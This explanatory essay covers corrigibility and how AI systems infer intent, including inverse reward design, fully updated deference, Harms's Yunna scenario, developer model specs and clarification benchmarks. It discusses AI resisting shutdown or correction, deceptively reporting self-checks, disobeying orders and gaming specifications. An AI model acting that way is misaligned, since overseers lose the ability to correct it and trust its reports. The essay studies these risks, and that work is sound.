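People can lose the chance to correct a system even if nothing is trying to stop them. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an "Outcome Pump", a mindless device that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. Its user's mother is trapped in a burning building, so he sets the pump to favour futures in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air.

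The pump has a safeguard called the Emergency Regret Button. The pump strongly disfavours any future in which the user presses the button, which should rule out results he would regret. He starts to reach for it, but a burning beam falls and kills him before he can press it.

The safeguard makes a future more likely if the user has nothing to regret in it or can't press the button. An explosion moves his mother furthest, so a future with both an explosion and his death scores very well.

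Yudkowsky added a note in 2024 saying that the story isn't about AI. He wrote the story to show how much information human values contain. A real training process can't reset time, but it can select in a similar way. If it penalises every run in which people intervene, it favours both runs that need no intervention and runs in which the system prevents one. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review*, some versions of reinforcement learning avoid this by making interruptions neutral to the agent, so that it doesn't learn to prevent them.

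### Working towards corrigibility by revision

If nobody can specify corrigibility exactly, people might build a roughly corrigible system and improve it with its cooperation. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose making corrigibility the system's overriding objective, so that it aims to empower the people in charge to guide, correct and control it. With no competing goal, it would have less reason to resist them.

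John Wentworth, whose essay on the failures of iterative design explained how faults stay hidden, was sure that ordinary training methods couldn't produce such a system. Max Harms replied in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (October 2025). He thinks that building a corrigible superintelligence would be reckless and would probably fail, but he doubts that anyone can know in advance that it must fail.

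Harms imagines an AI called Yunna, about as capable as a thousand brilliant people working closely together. Its developers have trained it on a huge number of carefully checked examples, such as shutting down when told to, or refusing and reporting another copy's invitation to scheme. They control how many copies run, read its plain-language reasoning, inspect its internal activity and set traps for it. Some of the examples are still wrong, so Yunna's version of corrigibility is slightly wrong too.

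He argues there is hope because a mostly corrigible system would help look for its own faults. Very cautious developers might also notice a sudden rise in its abilities and stop. Corrigibility seems a simpler target than all of human values, so researchers might work out what it requires by studying a real example. He also argues that many engineering fields make progress despite equally nasty problems.

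Harms offers rough estimates, which he describes as thinking out loud. He gives a 25% chance that a jump in ability ruins the attempt, a 50% chance that deception does, and a 70% chance that people's confusion about what they are aiming for does. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%.

In the comments, Wentworth objects that training selects for a system's outputs, not for how it produces them. A system can earn approval for reporting that it has searched its own mind for schemes, and writing the report may be easier than doing the search. Harms compares this to testing a student's algebra, where each harder test the student passes is some evidence of understanding, especially if the teacher has left the room. Wentworth answers that people who rely on indirect evidence often misunderstand what they are measuring so badly that they would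 do better to ignore the evidence.

The off-switch game gives some support to both. Yunna's willingness to be corrected is useful only if people's corrections are better than chance, and Harms himself thinks people's confusion is the most likely cause of failure. He has since become more pessimistic, and expects the visible faults to run out long before the system is reliably corrigible. Little evidence is available to settle the question. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Harms that same October for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, reports that essentially nobody had tested Harms's proposal with a benchmark or a training run.

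## Is it safer if the system infers what was meant?

Corrections take time and can come too late, so people might prefer a system that needs fewer of them. Such a system would treat a specification as evidence of the intended outcome and infer the rest. In Liu and colleagues' tests, every strong model delivered more of what the owner needed when it investigated than when it followed her instructions literally. But a system that infers intent works partly from a guess about what its user wants, and a wrong guess can be harder to find and change than a wrong instruction.

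### Treating a reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalized this idea as inverse reward design. In their example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward that works on maps of dirt and grass. The robot then encounters lava, which she never thought about. Her reward has no penalty for lava, so a robot that takes the reward literally may drive into it.

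Alice's reward shows what behaviour she wanted on the maps she had in mind. A different reward, with a huge penalty for lava, would have produced the same behaviour on those maps, so the robot has no reason to think she meant one rather than the other.

Let w be the reward that Alice wrote and t a candidate for her true reward. Let V(w, t) be the average value, judged by t, of what the robot does on the training maps when it follows w. The method assumes that

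P(w | t) ∝ exp(β × V(w, t))

In words, if t is what Alice really wants, she is more likely to write w the better w works on the training maps. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how good she is at designing rewards. At β = 0 she picks one at random. The robot then works backwards from the reward to what she wants:

P(t | w) ∝ P(w | t) × P(t)

Here P(t) is how likely the robot thought t was before it saw her reward.

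Suppose Alice can choose between two rewards, one that keeps the robot on dirt and one that lets it cut across grass, and β is 1. If she dislikes grass, the dirt route is worth 8 to her and the short cut 5, so she writes the first reward with probability e⁸/(e⁸ + e⁵), or about 95%. If she doesn't mind grass, the dirt route is worth 7 and the short cut 8, so she writes the first reward only 27% of the time. A robot that starts out treating the two cases as equally likely and then sees the first reward should assign a probability of 0.95/(0.95 + 0.27), or about 78%, to her disliking grass. It learns nothing about lava, because her views on lava make no difference to the value of either route.

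The robot still needs a way to account for its uncertainty when it chooses what to do. Say it thinks that crossing a lava square is equally likely to be worth −20, 0 or +20 to Alice. A short route over one such square is worth 6 plus the value of the lava, and a detour is worth 2. Lava is worth 0 on average, so a robot that maximises the average takes the short route, just as a literal robot would. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot judge each route by the worst of the plausible rewards. The short route then scores −14, so the robot takes the detour.

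The experiments used small grid worlds, with no lava on the training maps and about 5% lava on the test maps. The inferring robot entered lava much less often than the literal one. It also coped with a simple form of specification gaming. Two sensors gave matching readings for every square in training, but in the test one of them misread lava as the target. The literal robot could end up in the lava, while the inferring robot went to the target that both sensors identified correctly.

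The method still worked when the robot had no lava detector and received only raw sensor readings. Every version did much worse when Alice's reward depended on a classifier that labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, and would go around a giant pot of gold. The method also requires information about where the designer tested her reward, and it can't identify the true reward if that reward isn't among the candidates it considers. The researchers expect that a robot in doubt will have to ask the designer questions.

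### When disobeying pays

Inference can also improve on direct orders. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a person who gives a robot an order at each step. The robot can follow the order or do something else. Both want what is good for her, but only she knows what that is, and she sometimes gives the wrong order. The probability that she orders an action a is

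P(a) ∝ exp(value of a / n)

where a larger n means that she is more erratic. The robot uses her past orders to estimate what she values, then takes the action that looks best by that estimate.

If one action is worth 4 to her, another is worth 2 and n is 2, she orders the better action about 73% of the time. A robot that always obeys gives her an average value of 3.46. A robot that has learned what she values always picks the better action, which gives her 4. Milli and colleagues prove that, with a correct model of the person, the best inferring robot never does worse on average than an obedient one. Always obeying is best only if she never makes a mistake. The more erratic she is, the more the robot can eventually gain by inferring, but it learns more slowly because her orders are poorer evidence of what she values.

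All of this depends on the robot's model of her. In the example, a robot that has misunderstood her could pick the worse action every time and earn her 2. To do better than simply obeying her, it has to be right more than 73% of the time, which is how often she is right.

The model can be wrong by leaving out something the user cares about. For example, a household robot's model might cover price and taste but not allergies. If its owner usually bought the cheapest biscuits but one day ordered an expensive packet without nuts, the robot would assume the order was a mistake and buy the cheap ones.

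Milli and colleagues found this pattern in simulations. Robots whose models lacked some of the relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that simply followed orders. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but eventually did better than the robots that simply followed orders. A designer who is unsure what people care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

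They also suggest a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders, and after each one it fits its model to that order alone. The best action according to a sound model should nearly always match the order. If the two often differ, the model is probably missing a feature, and the robot goes on obeying. A robot with this test did better than an inferring robot without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

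The simulated person made random mistakes, but real people also make systematic ones, such as the shop owner's belief that a timed-out payment had failed. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

### Correcting a guess

A system that infers what its owner meant weighs her correction against its other evidence about what she wants, while a literal system changes its behavior as soon as she changes the specification.

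Suppose a robot is 99% sure that its owner wants the kitchen window open at night, and it knows that she gives the wrong order 10% of the time. She tells it to close the window. She is nine times as likely to give that order if she wants the window closed as if she wants it open, so the odds that she wants it open fall from 99 to 1 to 11 to 1. The robot is still 92% sure and leaves the window open. A second order lowers its confidence to 55%, and a third to 12%. A robot that began 99.99% sure would need five orders before it closed the window, and one that began completely certain would never close it. If the robot suspects that she is repeating the same mistake, each repeated order lowers its confidence by even less.

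She can't look up the guess and edit it either. In the lava world, the robot's beliefs were a set of numbers that a programmer could print. A language model has no such list of beliefs, and although its owner can ask what it is assuming, the answer may leave out the assumption that matters.

The objection known as fully updated deference takes this further. In the off-switch game, a robot waits for a person's decision because the decision tells it something about what she wants. The objection concerns a robot that has nothing left to learn:

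- It starts out unsure what people want, with a rule for learning this from their behaviour.
- It defers to them while they know something that it doesn't.
- It goes on observing until more evidence would hardly change its conclusion.
- From then on, an order to stop tells it nothing new, so it gains nothing by deferring and treats its conclusion as a fixed objective.

People lose little if the robot's conclusion is right, but if its learning rule was faulty, it may be confidently wrong and no longer open to correction. A robot that can foresee this may resist being switched off even earlier, because shutdown would prevent it from learning what people want and then acting on it.

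The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the objection as a reply by MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to the research programme of CHAI, Stuart Russell's group. The post gives the example of an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is very unsure which colour that is, but it has no doubt that it should make paperclips. If people shouted at it to stop, it might conclude that they disliked blue.

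Keeping an AI permanently uncertain about what people meant doesn't solve the problem, because an AI that can't learn from people has no reason to listen to them. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* argues that programmers must be able to observe and correct an AI even when its formula for learning from them is wrong.

Some defenders of inference reply that a system that correctly works out what people want has no good reason to keep deferring, because it will do at least as well without their corrections. They think the objection shows only that the learning rule must lead to the right answer given enough evidence. Critics answer that nobody knows how to write such a rule, which is why they wanted corrigibility.

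The disagreement is largely about whether people can more reliably describe how a system should learn their values than describe the values themselves. The lava example gives some reason for hope, since Alice never had to mention lava. But a learning rule is also a specification, and the person who writes it can leave something out.

### Where developers draw the line

OpenAI and Anthropic both ask their models to consider the wording of a request and the intention behind it. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) requires the assistant to follow instructions while "respecting their explicit wording and underlying intent". OpenAI gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all his files. To avoid this, the assistant should consider which actions depend on its assumptions about what the user wants, and ask questions where appropriate. OpenAI revised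 the document in August 2026, but the main changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern other matters, such as how models should treat teenagers. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models similarly asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally.

OpenAI also limits how far a model may rely on inference. When a user gives an instruction that contradicts an earlier one, the new instruction replaces the old, so the user shouldn't have to repeat it until the model becomes less confident in the earlier one. But the model may set aside an instruction that it suspects is a mistake. OpenAI writes down many default rules, including some that a model could in theory derive from general principles, because deriving them each time would make its behaviour less predictable.

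OpenAI also doesn't want its models to work out on their own what would benefit humanity and then pursue it. It wants them to follow the Model Spec and the instructions that apply, even when some people would dislike the result in a particular case. A model can therefore infer what a user meant by a request, but it shouldn't replace the request with its own view of what would benefit humanity.

Written rules need interpreting too. When OpenAI used a model to grade whether answers complied with the Model Spec, the grading was more accurate when each test included a short note on what compliance meant in that case. People had to write or check those notes.

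For everyday work, the most specific advice is in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, a guide for developers. When a user's intent is unclear, GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation. OpenAI suggests giving it more freedom on long tasks. The guide includes a sample prompt that tells the model to stop and ask only in these cases:

- The scope of the task changes significantly.
- Something concrete blocks the work.
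- The user has to make a decision.
- The next action is irreversible or destructive.

Otherwise, OpenAI recommends telling the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and to state them. Developers can also add a tool that lets the model ask a question and keep working on anything that doesn't depend on the answer.

This is sensible when wrong guesses do little harm. If a question takes the shop owner five minutes and a wrong guess loses her an hour, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above one in 12. If a wrong guess would delete the only copy of her accounts, it should ask even when it is nearly certain. But the agent can only state or ask about an assumption it has identified, and an agent that adds a payment retry may not identify "the first payment failed" as an assumption.

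### Checking the intention before the work starts

People can also approve a more exact version of their request before relying on the result. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) proposes that AI turn informal requests into specifications that a computer can check. These range from a few tests to full mathematical descriptions that software can use to generate correct code.

His example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a program might keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4. It might also drop every number that appears more than once and return 1, 3, 4. Both are reasonable readings, and the user may not notice which one she got. A single test with the expected answer settles which reading is correct.

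TiCoder, a system that Lahiri and his colleagues built, looks for such tests automatically. It has a language model write several programs, finds inputs for which their outputs differ, and asks the user whether a particular output is right. She answers yes, no or undefined, and TiCoder discards the programs that conflict with her answer. If she asks for the elements that two lists share, for example, it may ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. By answering no, she makes clear that she wants each shared element only once.

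In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%, and they found the work less mentally demanding. They could also reuse the tests they approved to check later versions. Accuracy improved greatly on a task that people often do badly, but the study was small and used short benchmark problems. Lahiri notes that comparing many candidate programs takes a lot of resources for larger pieces of software.

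The method also generates questions only where the candidates differ. If every version of the shop's retry module charges customers twice, TiCoder won't generate a question about double charges.

People can also approve a bad specification. In another of Lahiri's examples, a model wrote a specification for finding the elements that two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. An automatic check caught the gap by altering correct answers and testing whether the specification rejected the altered versions. The check found three specifications that the experts had mislabelled, and two that were self-contradictory because of copying errors.

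Such a check still needs correct answers to start from, and Lahiri says that only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is right. Model-written conditions on a program's output caught only one in eight real bugs in a collection of Java projects, though these included some that an older tool had missed.

### Questions the owner can't answer

In 2026, several groups published tests of whether agents ask for clarification when they should. According to Liu and colleagues, three of these (Ambig-SWE, HiL-Bench and SWE-Interact) assume that the user knows everything the task requires but has not said it all. Asking works well in that situation, provided the agent recognises what is missing.

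The shop owner, by contrast, would confidently say yes if an agent asked her whether a timed-out payment had failed, but the useful answer is in the request logs. Liu and colleagues let their agents question the simulated owner, and told the inferring agents to do so when needed, but these agents still did far worse than with the full specification. In 10 of the 100 failed runs the researchers examined, the main fault was that the agent acted on an owner's mistaken belief even though the project's records contradicted it.

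Liu and colleagues also had three models write a plan before starting work, but this didn't help either. The share of tasks completed at the first delivery stayed at 3.1% for GPT-5.6-Luna, fell from 21.9% to 17.2% for Kimi-K3, and fell from 25.0% to 21.9% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The agents often stopped investigating too early and then carried out a plan that covered only part of the task.

Inference helped mostly before the first delivery. After that, the eight strong models met at most 17.6% of the remaining unstated requirements before the owner complained about them, but did much better on those she had complained about. So even agents that were free to infer anything made most of their later progress because someone had noticed a fault.

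If a specification leaves out four requirements, a literal agent would fail four times, once for each. An agent that infers two of them fails twice, or three times if it also makes a wrong guess. The owner has less to correct, but she still has to recognise each failure. This may become harder, because a person who has received ten good deliveries in a row is likely to check the eleventh less carefully.

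The table compares the three approaches on the five conditions for safe correction.

| Condition | Literal following | Inference | Asking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm of one round is bearable | Any gap can do harm before the owner corrects it | Fewer gaps do harm, but wrong guesses can add new harm | Questions can prevent harm if the agent knows what to ask |
| Someone notices | The owner can compare the result with her own words | She may have to discover a guess that she never saw | She can catch a misreading early, but not a requirement she doesn't know about |
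| The revision fixes the rule | She has to work out the rule and write it down | The system may infer the rule from one complaint, but often doesn't | Approved tests record part of the rule for later versions |
| The system does not game the new specification | Low risk if it only carries out the words, high if training rewards a score | Lower risk if it acts on the inferred aim, but that aim may itself contain errors to exploit | It can still exploit whatever the approved tests leave out |
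| The system accepts the change | A new instruction replaces the old one, but a fixed score can give a reason to resist | A correction counts as evidence, and a confident system may give it little weight | Depends on whether the system treats the answer as an instruction or as evidence |
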